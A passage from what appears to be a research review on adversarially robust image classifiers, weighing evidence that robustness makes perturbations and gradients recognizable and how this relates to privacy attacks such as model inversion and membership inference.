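The distilled network is also weak evidence. The paper presents it as smooth but badly oriented, yet its images were more recognizable than the ordinary network's, which the paper attributes to some of the teacher's orientation carrying over. It is also doubtful that the network was smooth in the relevant sense, since tiny perturbations changed its predictions. That leaves the constant classifier as the only clear case of smoothness without orientation, and a constant classifier has no decision boundary. The results support the more modest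 conclusion that smoothing a network can make its perturbations more recognizable as long as the network still tells the classes apart.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Helland and VanHoudnos judged the images by eye, knowing which class each attack targeted. They acknowledge that some of the ordinary network's images became identifiable only in hindsight. People who did not know the target might have divided the images differently between "parts" and "objects", or ranked TRADES and PGD differently.

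They also used only one architecture and trained each network with a single random seed. The large differences between the undefended and min-max networks are probably not due to chance, because they agree with the findings of Tsipras et al. and Kaur et al. The difference between TRADES and PGD doesn't have this support, so it could be due to chance.

The most serious problem is that the method and its strength changed together. "Weak" and "strong" describe how robust the networks turned out to be, but the penalties were also weighted very differently. The gradient penalty had 64 times the weight that the first-order expansion gives, compared with 1.5 times for Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. The Fisher penalty had a β of 1, although the TRADES network it was meant to approximate had a β of 6. Its total weight, ε²/2, was about 0.0005.

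The activation function may also have mattered. ResNet-18 normally uses ReLU, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that ReLU networks train very badly with gradient penalties. This would fit the low clean accuracy of the penalised networks. Their images may have shown only parts of objects because the networks were poor classifiers, rather than because they were not smooth enough.

### Three meanings of "trade-off"

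People can mean three things when they say that robustness trades off against recognizability, and the experiment bears on each differently.

They may use "trade-off" to mean only that robustness and recognizability change together, as Helland and VanHoudnos do. The three broad groups of networks support that reading, but this relationship isn't a trade-off, because the two properties rise together.

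The results may mean that anyone who wants a robust network must accept perturbations that reveal something about its training data. This privacy conflict worries Helland and VanHoudnos, but their experiment does not include a privacy attack. They assume that such attacks will exist wherever someone can generate recognizable patterns without the training data.

They may instead mean a trade-off in the ordinary sense, where beyond some point more robustness makes perturbations less recognizable. The evidence here is one TRADES network that looked slightly worse than its neighbours and another that had stopped classifying. The experiment tested no values between β = 6 and β = 10,000. Finding such a turning point requires varying the strength of a single method.

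### Model inversion

The privacy concern has the most evidence from other researchers. Much of it comes from model inversion, an attack that Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart introduced in 2015. The attacker has the network but not its training images, and searches for an input x with a high score for class k:

min over x of 1 − fₖ(x)

Minimising either 1 − fₖ or the cross-entropy loss −log fₖ maximises fₖ. Model inversion is therefore a targeted attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation, as Helland and VanHoudnos show in an appendix. The images in their experiment were already model inversions.

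They noticed that perturbations towards "horse" often included a rider. About 20% of the horse images in the CIFAR-10 training set, roughly 1,000 of 5,000, have riders. Someone with only the network's weights could have discovered that riders were common in these images. The observation is anecdotal, and it concerns a pattern shared by many photographs, which is less sensitive than the contents of any one of them.

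In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) had already compared model inversion on ordinary and robust CIFAR-10 networks. They attacked two ordinary networks and one trained on perturbations of up to 10 brightness steps. Each attack started from a plain grey image and altered it to raise the logit of the chosen class. The robust network produced clear images of single objects, while the ordinary ones produced sharp lines, checker patterns and repeated fragments.

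The attack's progress helps explain the difference. An ordinary network classified the image as a bird within 3 steps, while the robust network of the same design took 1,136. By the end of the attack, the "bird" logit on the ordinary network had reached 150, compared with an average of 11 on training images. When Mejia and colleagues gave the ordinary network the bird image generated from the robust network, the logit was 21. So the ordinary network responded more strongly to a recognizable bird than to a typical training image, but it responded far more strongly to meaningless patterns, and the attack found those first.

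Mejia and colleagues also tried to measure how closely the reconstructions matched real training data. They used the attacked network's features to find the training image most similar to each reconstruction, then measured the ℓ2 distance between the two. The average distance was 82.4 for the robust network, and 97.1 and 132.5 for the ordinary ones. (They call this distance "privacy loss", although a smaller distance means that more information has leaked.) This measure is weak because the nearest images were selected using different features for each network, and because high-contrast patterns are far from any photograph in pixel distance whether or not they reveal anything about the training data.

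Other observations by Mejia and colleagues suggest that the network revealed what the images of a class had in common. Planes appeared against blue sky and boats on water, while dogs, which have varied backgrounds in CIFAR-10, appeared against plain contrasting colours. Lettering on trucks and logos on planes came out as blurred lines. An attack that recovered stored photographs should leave a training photograph unchanged, but when they started the attack from one of a cat, it sharpened the cat and began to blur a person's foot and trousers in the background.

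### Membership inference

A second kind of attack aims to determine only whether a particular image was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example when all the training images come from patients at one hospital. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, used a simple version in which the attacker guesses that an image is a member if the network's score for the correct class exceeds a threshold. They measured the score on either the clean image or an attacked copy. Half of the images they tested were members, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

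On CIFAR-10, the best attack was right 57.4% of the time against an ordinary network, 75.7% against a PGD-trained one and 67.1% against one trained with TRADES. Song and colleagues tested six defences, three of them with mathematical guarantees of robustness, and found that all six increased the risk.

They explain this by the gap between training and test images. Robust training makes the output stable around the training images, but much of that stability does not carry over to new ones. Under attack, the PGD-trained network was 96.1% accurate on training images but only 46.6% accurate on test images. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever the network classified the perturbed image correctly would be right on 96.1% of members and 53.4% of non-members. The average is 74.7%, which is almost all of the measured result.

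This explanation does not involve recognizable images, and it predicts that leakage should follow the gap more closely than it follows robustness. The TRADES results agree. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES network had the same robust accuracy on test images as the PGD network (46.5%), but a lower accuracy on attacked training images (76.1%), and it leaked less. On the other two datasets, TRADES was more robust than PGD and still leaked less:

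| Dataset | Robust accuracy: PGD | Robust accuracy: TRADES | Membership attack: PGD | Membership attack: TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.6% | 46.5% | 75.7% | 67.1% |
| Yale Face | 77.6% | 83.9% | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 68.1% | 72.4% | 64.5% | 58.8% |

A recent review, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes membership leakage as increasing with a model's robustness. That is roughly true when robust networks are compared with ordinary ones, but these figures show that the pattern does not hold between two robust networks. Reducing the gap could in principle reduce this leakage without making the network less robust.

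### Reconstructing faces

A picture of a typical horse reveals little private information, but in face recognition each class is one person, so a picture of what a class has in common shows that person's face. Recent attacks on face-recognition networks use a generator, a separate network trained to produce realistic faces. They search its outputs, rather than all possible arrangements of pixels, for a face that the attacked network assigns to the target person. The generator cannot produce most of the meaningless patterns that made the attack fail on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

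As a result, ordinary networks are not private either. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) attacked ordinary networks trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. A separate classifier, the evaluator, identified the right person in 84% of the reconstructions.

Torp and colleagues then asked why some networks leak less than others. They took 18 networks, some undefended and some with one of three privacy defences, and used each network's clean and robust accuracy to predict the share of reconstructions that succeeded. The predictions fit very closely (a pseudo-R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), and clean accuracy added little once robust accuracy was included. The defences seemed to protect privacy by making the networks less robust.

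However, almost none of these networks had robust accuracy above zero at the usual budget of 8/255, so Torp and colleagues used much smaller budgets, the largest of which was less than two thirds of one brightness step. The fit therefore describes differences among networks that any ordinary attack would defeat.

To test for cause and effect, they trained networks to be fragile on purpose. Their anti-adversarial training picks a random wrong class t for each image and rewards the network for being fooled:

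min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + λ · min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, t) ]

The second term is small when a tiny perturbation towards class t makes the network classify the input as t, so training makes the network more likely to use faint patterns that people cannot see. In an experiment with ten networks, five of them trained this way, the share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%.

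Two further experiments suggest that the attack recovers the features that distinguish a person across photographs, rather than the photographs themselves. A network trained with shuffled labels memorised 99.6% of its training set, but the faces the attack reconstructed from it looked nothing like the real ones. When Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels in the training images before training, the evaluator still identified the right person in 59% of the reconstructions.

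### Whether adversarial training makes faces easier to reconstruct

Torp and colleagues had left adversarially trained networks out of their analysis. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, included them, and found that the answer depends on the evaluator. They scored the same reconstructions with a standard evaluator and with one that had itself had adversarial training. These are the results for FaceScrub:

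| Attacked network | Clean accuracy | Identified by standard evaluator | Identified by robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial training, smaller budget | 92.8% | 67.6% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial training, larger budget | 89.1% | 43.0% | 90.1% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 94.1% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

Adversarial training appeared to protect the faces when measured with the standard evaluator, but to expose them when measured with the robust one. Smith and colleagues do not treat either result as the truth, but they argue that the standard evaluator misses visible facial structure. That is plausible, though a robust evaluator may also be biased towards images from a robust network because the two rely on similar features.

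A third measure is inconclusive. FaceNet, another face-recognition network, measures the distance between each reconstruction and real photographs of the person, with a lower distance meaning a closer match. The distance was 0.81 for the ordinary network, 0.76 for the network trained with the smaller adversarial budget and 0.85 for the one trained with the larger budget. When Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss and raised its learning rate tenfold, the ordinary network's distance fell to 0.71, the lowest of the three networks. A trial in which people matched reconstructions to photographs would be stronger evidence than any of these scores.

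A larger training budget also did not clearly increase the leak, although *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) suggests that it may. On FaceScrub, the network with the larger budget leaked less, as measured by both evaluators and by FaceNet distance. On CelebA, a second collection of celebrity faces, it leaked slightly more as measured by the robust evaluator (73.4% against 71.3%) and less as measured by the standard one.

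The result for anti-adversarial training is firmer because it held with both evaluators and the stronger attacks did not raise the 5.8% figure. The evidence that making a network very fragile hides faces is therefore better than the evidence that making it robust exposes them further.

Other defences were less effective. NegLS, for example, weakens the gradients that the attack uses. The standard attack succeeded on only 10.5% of reconstructions against it, but the changed attack succeeded on 69.2%. A formula fitted only to undefended networks and the three original defences was used to predict leakage for the other training methods. Using the stronger attacks and the robust evaluator reduced its typical error from 28 to 16 percentage points. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can prevent reconstruction without making the network less robust.

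They also looked for a direct link between leakage and the appearance of the gradients. The adversarially trained networks' gradients traced the eyes, nose and mouth most clearly, as the privacy concern would suggest. But NegLS also had face-like gradients, even though the standard attack failed against it. Trap-MID, another defence, had sparse gradients that looked much less like faces, yet the changed attack succeeded on 87.3% of its reconstructions. They scored how well each network's gradients matched the directions in which the generator could move, and this score predicted leakage far less well than robust accuracy did.

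## How recognizability changes from weak to excessive robustness

Unlike Helland and VanHoudnos, several researchers have varied only the strength of a single training method. In their experiments, input gradients begin to follow an image's contents at very low strengths and usually keep improving as the strength rises. The gradients get worse only when training has made a network so insensitive that its clean accuracy falls steeply.

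### Adversarial training with very small budgets

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, examined how little adversarial training is enough. They trained five networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and four with ℓ∞ budgets between 1/255 and 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
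|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

They then displayed each network's input gradients and ran an untargeted attack with a budget of 32/255. The ordinary network's gradients were noisy, and the attack only added noise to the photographs. The gradients of all four adversarially trained networks followed the objects in the images, and the attack turned a cat into a dog, a frog into a deer and a truck into a car. The gradients of the network trained at 1/255 therefore looked aligned, although an attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 could fool it on more than 95% of images.

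In *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Sandoval-Segura (2022) extended the finding about gradients to networks that label every pixel of a photograph. He understates the robustness of Aggarwal and colleagues' weakly trained networks when he describes it as little or none. The network trained at 1/255 resisted only small perturbations, but at 4/255 it was still right on about a third of the images, while the ordinary network was right on almost none.

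Weak adversarial training may sometimes reduce accuracy, even though the table shows no loss. The ordinary network's accuracy of 90.88% is low for its design, since Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with a wide network and ordinary training. A better-trained ordinary network might have been clearly more accurate than the one trained at 1/255.

### Why a weak penalty may do less

The two penalised networks of Helland and VanHoudnos produced only parts of objects. A budget of a single brightness step did better, which is surprising because one of the penalised networks had a gradient penalty with 64 times the weight that the first-order expansion gives.

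Changing each pixel by even one brightness step can raise an ordinary network's loss substantially. Li and Spratling measured an average gradient ℓ1 norm of 276 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack with a budget of 1/255 therefore raises the loss by about 276/255, or 1.1, to first order. A confident correct prediction has a loss close to zero, so training can greatly reduce the loss under attack by shrinking the gradient. Helland and VanHoudnos's other penalty, the Fisher penalty, was probably far too weak to have a comparable effect.

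Their gradient penalty was not weak in theory, and more likely failed because the network trained badly, with only 15 epochs and probably ReLU activations. The theory gives attacks no advantage over a correctly weighted penalty at small budgets, because the bound on the first-order expansion's error is 64 times smaller at 1/255 than at 8/255.

Gradient penalties can improve gradients when researchers tune them. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, added λ‖∇ₓL‖² to the ordinary loss and varied λ. They fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 at seven values from 10⁴ to 10⁷, and trained 16 small networks on MNIST with values from 10 to 180,000, stopping where the networks began to degenerate. (Such weights mean little outside the program that uses them. Storing pixel values as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes the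 gradient 255 times smaller and this penalty about 65,000 times smaller.)

They measured how closely a gradient resembles its image with a quantity called alignment:

α(x) = |x·g| / ‖g‖₂

Here g is the gradient of the predicted class's score. The alignment α(x) is large when g points in the same direction as the image, treated as a vector, or in the opposite direction. In a linear two-class model with no constant term, α(x) equals the ℓ2 distance from the image to the decision boundary, so alignment and robustness are equal.

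The link is looser for deep networks. Etmann and colleagues attacked 1,000 images per network. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, up to the strongest penalty. On MNIST, it rose at first, then levelled off while the networks kept becoming more robust. Their explanation is that a network's score contains a part that depends on x·g and a remainder that comes from constants inside the network. On MNIST, the remainder grew suddenly at about the robustness where alignment levelled off.

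Alignment is only a rough measure of recognizability. It ignores the class, so a gradient that copied the whole photograph, including the background, would get the highest possible score. It also depends on how a program encodes colours and brightness. On ImageNet, alignment and robustness showed no visible correlation across images within a network, so the relationship there is only between averages.

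### Stronger attacks and stronger noise

Natural images occupy a thin region of pixel space called the data manifold. A change to an image is on-manifold if the image stays in that region and off-manifold if it leaves. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) used this distinction in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* to test whether stronger adversarial training makes perturbed images look more natural.

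Nobody has an exact description of the manifold, so they approximated it with a generative model called a VAE-GAN. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers (128 for a CIFAR-10 image), and its decoder turns the list back into a picture. During training, a further network tries to tell the decoder's pictures from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards natural-looking output. Passing an image through the encoder and decoder gives a nearby picture on the approximate manifold, and the distance to it is

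d(x) = ‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖₂

Kim and colleagues did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. For each dataset, they trained networks against attacks of several strengths, then perturbed test images with a large ℓ2 budget. On CIFAR-10, this budget was enough to change every pixel value by about a tenth of the brightness range. On all three datasets, the perturbed images were closer to the manifold when the network they were made to attack had been adversarially trained, and closer still when the training attack had been stronger.

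The strongest ℓ∞ training attack on CIFAR-10 in this experiment had a budget of about 2.5 brightness steps, so the result covers only the lower part of the usual range of budgets. The distance d(x) also partly measures noise, because a VAE-GAN cannot reproduce noise well. A small d(x) means that an image is natural as measured by the generative model, but people may not recognize a particular class in it.

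Randomized smoothing gives a similar result, but its strength is measured by the standard deviation σ of the noise. Kaur and colleagues compared σ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and found that stronger noise tended to turn scattered fragments into whole objects.

In this method, σ directly controls the smoothness. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class scores after averaging over the noise, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

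(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the prediction. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With scores of 0.9 and 0.05, the guaranteed distance is 0.37 at σ = 0.25 and 1.46 at σ = 1.0. The real gain is smaller, because stronger noise makes the image harder to classify and brings the scores closer together.

In one side experiment, Kaur and colleagues separated robustness from the noise level. They replaced the underlying network, trained on images with random noise, with one trained on attacks against the smoothed classifier. Earlier research had found that this training gives much better guaranteed accuracy. The images did not look very different, so more robustness at the same noise level brought no obvious gain in recognizability, though the researchers judged all these images by eye.

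### Testing gradients by removing pixels

A gradient can look sharp without identifying the pixels that matter for classification. Kim and colleagues therefore also used two pixel-removal tests, in which they trained new networks on the altered images:

- **Remove and retrain (ROAR):** replace the pixels that the gradient ranks as most important with a constant value, train a new network on the altered dataset, and measure its accuracy. A good ranking makes accuracy fall a lot.
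- **Keep and retrain (KAR):** replace the pixels ranked as least important instead. A good ranking makes accuracy fall only a little.

Without retraining, a network may fail on pictures with blanked-out pixels simply because it has never seen any. Kim and colleagues replaced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, trained three new networks for each fraction, and plotted accuracy against the fraction replaced. A gradient's score is the area by which its curve beats that of a random ranking.

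They calculated these scores on CIFAR-10 for networks trained at 21 ℓ2 budgets and apparently 21 ℓ∞ budgets. (The paper gives the largest ℓ∞ budget as 0.4, but the step size suggests this is a misprint for 0.04, or about five brightness steps.) They ranked pixels both by the loss gradient and by the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value.

Stronger training attacks gave better scores on both tests, except for the plain gradient in the keep-and-retrain test on networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gave better scores than using the gradient alone.

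Gradients from ℓ2-trained networks were better at finding the important pixels for a given clean accuracy, while those from ℓ∞-trained networks were better at finding the unimportant ones. The ℓ∞ gradients were sparse and broken up, whereas the ℓ2 gradients were smoother and more spread out. This fits the gradient penalties implied by the two attacks, which are ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks.

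Kim and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the gradient better reflect what the network has learned. Their tests support the slightly different claim that the selected pixels carry more information about the class for a newly trained network, which may not use the same pixels as the original. The networks were also small, and the ordinarily trained one had a clean accuracy of only 73.6%.

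### What is lost in clean accuracy

In the same experiment, gradient quality fell almost steadily as clean accuracy rose, with the same exception for ℓ2 training. At least within this range of budgets, getting the best gradients from adversarial training therefore means accepting a less accurate network.

Kim and colleagues propose two ways around this. One is to combine adversarial training with better pixel-ranking methods, such as Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. They reason that multiplying by the pixel value already helped, so more elaborate methods might get good rankings from a less strongly trained network. The other is to improve ℓ∞ adversarial training, which gave a large advantage in the keep-and-retrain test and only a slight disadvantage in the other test. They tested neither proposal. A better ranking method would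 leave the network unchanged, so it could improve explanations but wouldn't make the network's perturbations more recognizable.

Since weak adversarial training costs little accuracy, it may be the best choice for tasks that need both accurate predictions and good features. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this with photographs of 200 species of birds. They trained networks only to name the species, then used a heatmap of each network's internal activity to draw a box around the bird. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area that the two boxes covered together. The budgets are presumably in brightness steps:

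| Training budget | Species correct | Box correct, given the true species | Species and box both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 81.12% | 60.37% | 50.00% |
| 0.5 | 78.69% | 77.93% | 61.03% |
| 1 | 75.88% | 74.55% | 55.89% |
| 2 | 70.02% | 69.93% | 50.10% |

The boxes were best at the smallest budget and became worse at larger ones. Wrong species names explain only part of this decline, because the boxes also became worse when the program supplied the true species.

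They found a similar pattern when they tested networks on a different dataset from the one used for training. Networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in street photographs, were tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their accuracy was 54.0% after ordinary training, about 76% with budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, 77.3% at 4/255 and 69.3% at 8/255. Networks trained on MNIST and tested on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, did best with a budget of 0.1, reaching 82.4%. At 0.3 they reached 74.0%, slightly below the 75.1% of the ordinary network.

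These results show that the most useful training strength can be well below the one that gives the most robustness, but they are indirect evidence about gradients because the heatmaps came from internal activity, not the input gradient. Training with random noise, without attacks, also produced most of the gain in classifying unfamiliar digits. It reached 74.7% on MNIST at the lowest noise level, compared with 76.0% for adversarial training at the smallest budget.

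### The rise and fall of gradient alignment

None of these experiments pushed a network until it could hardly classify. Srinivas and colleagues did, using ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and four training methods:

- a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient;
- a penalty on the change in the output when random noise is added to the image;
- ordinary training on noisy images, as in randomized smoothing;
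- adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks.

They measured the quality of the gradients by comparing them with a diffusion model, a generative model that makes pictures by removing noise step by step. Such a model contains a denoiser D(x, σ), which takes an image with noise of strength σ and estimates the clean image. From this they calculated

score(x) = (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

This "score" (not a class score) estimates the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the image x. It points from x towards images that are more likely under the diffusion model. A classifier whose gradient resembles the score is sensitive to changes that make an image look more natural.

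Srinivas and colleagues compared the two pictures using LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity. LPIPS feeds both pictures into an older image network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. This difference matches people's judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. They plot one minus the LPIPS distance, so higher values mean the pictures are more similar.

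Their main curves average ten random seeds. For every method, similarity to the score increased gradually with training strength, peaked at an intermediate strength while the networks were still accurate, and then declined.

They also measured what changed inside this range. An autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images, gave them 128 on-manifold directions at each CIFAR-10 image, out of 3,072 dimensions. They added random changes of a fixed size, either within those directions or at right angles to them, and recorded how far the classifier's output moved. The results divide into three regimes:

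| Regime | Response to off-manifold changes | Response to on-manifold changes | Clean accuracy | Gradient's similarity to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Larger than on-manifold | Large | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Small | Still large | High | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Small | Small | Falls steeply | Declining |

As the strength increased, the off-manifold response shrank first, while the on-manifold response stayed about the same. When the on-manifold response later began to shrink, clean accuracy fell too. The middle regime is named after the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible classifier given perfect knowledge of how the images of each class arise.

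The decline seen on CIFAR-10 also occurs on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. When Srinivas and colleagues trained networks on these pictures with very large adversarial budgets, both accuracy and similarity fell. On full-size ImageNet, they used networks that other researchers had already trained, and similarity only rose, probably because those networks were not robust enough to reach the decline.

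The peak found with a gradient penalty also helps interpret the weak results of Helland and VanHoudnos. Srinivas and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and lowered the learning rate in proportion to each increase in the penalty. With these carefully chosen settings, the gradient penalty produced the same rise and fall in recognizability as adversarial training.

LPIPS suits photographs, so it may agree less well with human judgement when applied to gradients displayed as pictures. The main CIFAR-10 comparison summed the gradients of all ten classes and used a diffusion model that ignores class, so it tested for natural image structure rather than features of a particular class. Srinivas and colleagues repeated the comparison with single-class gradients and a diffusion model that takes class into account, and the curves had the same shape.

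### Networks with a fixed limit on their slope

A penalty discourages steep outputs near the training images, but a network's design can also rule them out everywhere. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if, for every pair of images,

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖₂

In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) built networks whose output f(x) changes by at most one unit per unit of distance between inputs. They did this by making every layer 1-Lipschitz. In a two-class network, the sign of f(x) gives the class, so no perturbation shorter than |f(x)| can change the class.

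They trained these networks with the loss

E₋[f(x)] − E₊[f(x)] + λ · E[max(0, m − y·f(x))]

E₋ and E₊ are averages over the two classes, and the label y is −1 or +1. The first two terms push the outputs for the two classes as far apart as the limit on the slope allows. The last term penalises images whose output is not on the correct side of zero by at least m, and λ sets its weight.

This loss is linked to optimal transport, which pairs the images of one class with those of the other so that the total distance is as small as possible. For the best possible f, the outputs for two paired images differ by exactly the distance between them. Since the slope of f can never exceed 1, it must equal 1 along the whole line between the two images, and the gradient must point along that line. Following the gradient therefore leads towards an actual image of the other class. A trained network only approximates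 the best f, so this is not guaranteed in practice.

The images were clearer with fewer classes. Following the gradient turned one handwritten digit into another and changed hair colour or opened mouths in celebrity portraits. Serrurier and colleagues found such changes less convincing on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. When they generated a picture for a whole class, as in model inversion, the constrained ImageNet network still produced recognizable goldfish and butterflies, while the ordinary one produced noise.

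They also compared gradients with maps of the image regions that people find important for recognizing the object. The constrained network agreed with people better than any of more than 100 other networks, including one trained specifically to do so. In an ImageNet test that replaced pixels with random noise, the correlation between a pixel's importance in the gradient and the resulting drop in the class score was 0.240 for the constrained network and 0.004 for the ordinary one. When black pixels were used instead, the correlations were 0.147 and 0.049.

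Constraining the network lowered clean accuracy slightly on easy tasks, such as telling cats from dogs (from 98% to 96%), and more on ImageNet (from 75% to 67%). A constrained network with twice as many parameters reached 70% on ImageNet and also agreed better with people.

These experiments compare constrained networks with unconstrained ones, so they do not show how recognizability depends on the strictness of the constraint. Serrurier and colleagues always limited the slope to 1 and chose different values of the adjustable settings, m and λ, for each dataset. For ImageNet they used a very small m of 0.05 and a λ of 500, which favour accuracy over robustness. This network, too, may therefore have had good gradients with only modest robustness.

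### How far the answer depends on the measure

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies tested different ranges of strengths. Kim and colleagues probably stopped at about five brightness steps, and Etmann and colleagues stopped when their MNIST networks began to degenerate. Both would have missed a decline that starts only when accuracy collapses. They found steady improvement, as would be expected on the rising part of Srinivas and colleagues' curve.

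The best training strength still varies with what researchers measure. Gradients already look aligned to the eye at a budget of 1/255. Locating birds works best at the smallest budget, and reading unfamiliar digits works best at a small or moderate one. Similarity to a diffusion model's score peaks at a higher training strength than the one where improvement first appears. This peak can't be placed on a common scale with the others because ℓ2 budgets, noise levels and penalty weights are different quantities, and the networks also differ.

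These experiments also measured the decline in single gradients, whereas recognizability is a property of the images that large-budget attacks produce. Apart from Helland and VanHoudnos's constant classifier, none of them shows such images from an excessively robust network. An attack might still produce a recognizable image after hundreds of steps even if the gradient at one image looks poor, although this seems unlikely once a network has stopped responding to on-manifold changes.

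In the declining part of the curve, Srinivas and colleagues measured robustness by how little the output moves. This measure can keep improving until the network gives the same answer to every input. Robust accuracy can't keep improving in this way, because it can never exceed clean accuracy and must eventually fall with it. Past the peak, then, gradients become less recognizable as the network becomes less sensitive, but the network doesn't necessarily give more correct answers under attack. To show a trade-off with robust accuracy, researchers would need to show that gradients start to deteriorate before robust accuracy reaches its maximum.

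## Why robust models have recognizable gradients

Two classifiers can give the same output on every image in a dataset and still have very different gradients. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values x₁ and x₂. Every image of class A is at (1, 0) and every image of class B is at (−1, 0), so the data lie along the horizontal axis. A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts A if the score is positive.

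The weights (1, 10) and (1, 0) both give a score of 1 for A and −1 for B. The distance from an image to the decision boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of the weight vector, and the gradient of the score is the weight vector itself:

| Weights | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Nearest boundary point | Share of the squared gradient pointing off the data |
|---|---|---|---|
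| (1, 10) | 1/√101 ≈ 0.0995 | (0.99, −0.10) | 100/101 ≈ 99% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0% |

An attacker facing the weights (1, 10) moves the image almost straight down, where it looks hardly any more like class B. If the weights are (1, 0), the attacker has to move the image along the axis towards B, and a step of length 2 lands exactly on a real B image.

The ordinary loss is the same for both classifiers, so minimizing it favours neither. The squared gradient is 101 for the fragile weights and 1 for the robust ones, so even a small penalty on it favours the robust ones. Several explanations of recognizable gradients build on this contrast, but they differ on what the vertical direction corresponds to in real images.

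### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed the geometric version of this idea. They objected to Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many tiny pixel changes add up. The score also grows with the number of pixels, they argued, so the perturbation's relative effect stays the same. When they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier looked no fainter or stronger than before.

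They also built a dataset on which a linear classifier has no adversarial perturbations. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half, and following its gradient turned the black half white, which produced a true member of the other class.

In one explanation, a decision boundary can separate the classes well on the data manifold and continue outside it at any angle. If the boundary tilts so far that it runs almost parallel to the manifold, it passes very close to every image.

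Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer average image. That classifier's weights point from one average to the other. In the two-dimensional example, they point along the horizontal axis, and the weights (1, 10) are tilted 84 degrees away from it.

Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data do not vary changes no classifications, and if the data vary only slightly in that direction, it changes very few. Tanay and Griffin calculate an example in which normally distributed data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifications.

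Some tilt is useful because the nearest-centroid classifier is rarely the most accurate. Tanay and Griffin therefore distinguish the vulnerability of the most accurate linear boundary from the extra vulnerability caused by overfitting. Regularisation can remove the extra vulnerability without reducing accuracy. In their experiments with support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, very strong regularisation brought the boundary close to the nearest-centroid one.

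At that limit, the gradient is the difference between two average images. For 3s and 7s, it looks like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted from it. Tanay and Griffin found that the weights of Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression already looked much like this. Both teams judged the same picture by eye, and Tanay and Griffin dispute the earlier team's remark that people could not readily recognize the perturbation.

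Tanay and Griffin analysed only linear classifiers. Kim and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so removing the tilt would turn the gradient back towards the data manifold. They tested this on three small networks that separated two clouds of points in a plane. The ordinary network had a tilted boundary, and attacks on it pushed points outside both clouds. Attacks on the adversarially trained networks pushed points towards the other cloud, and training on a stronger attack removed more of the tilt.

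They did not prove the conjecture for real images. They found that perturbed images stay closer to an approximate manifold after adversarial training, which is consistent with the conjecture, but they did not measure the boundary's angle in those networks.

### Robustness off the data manifold

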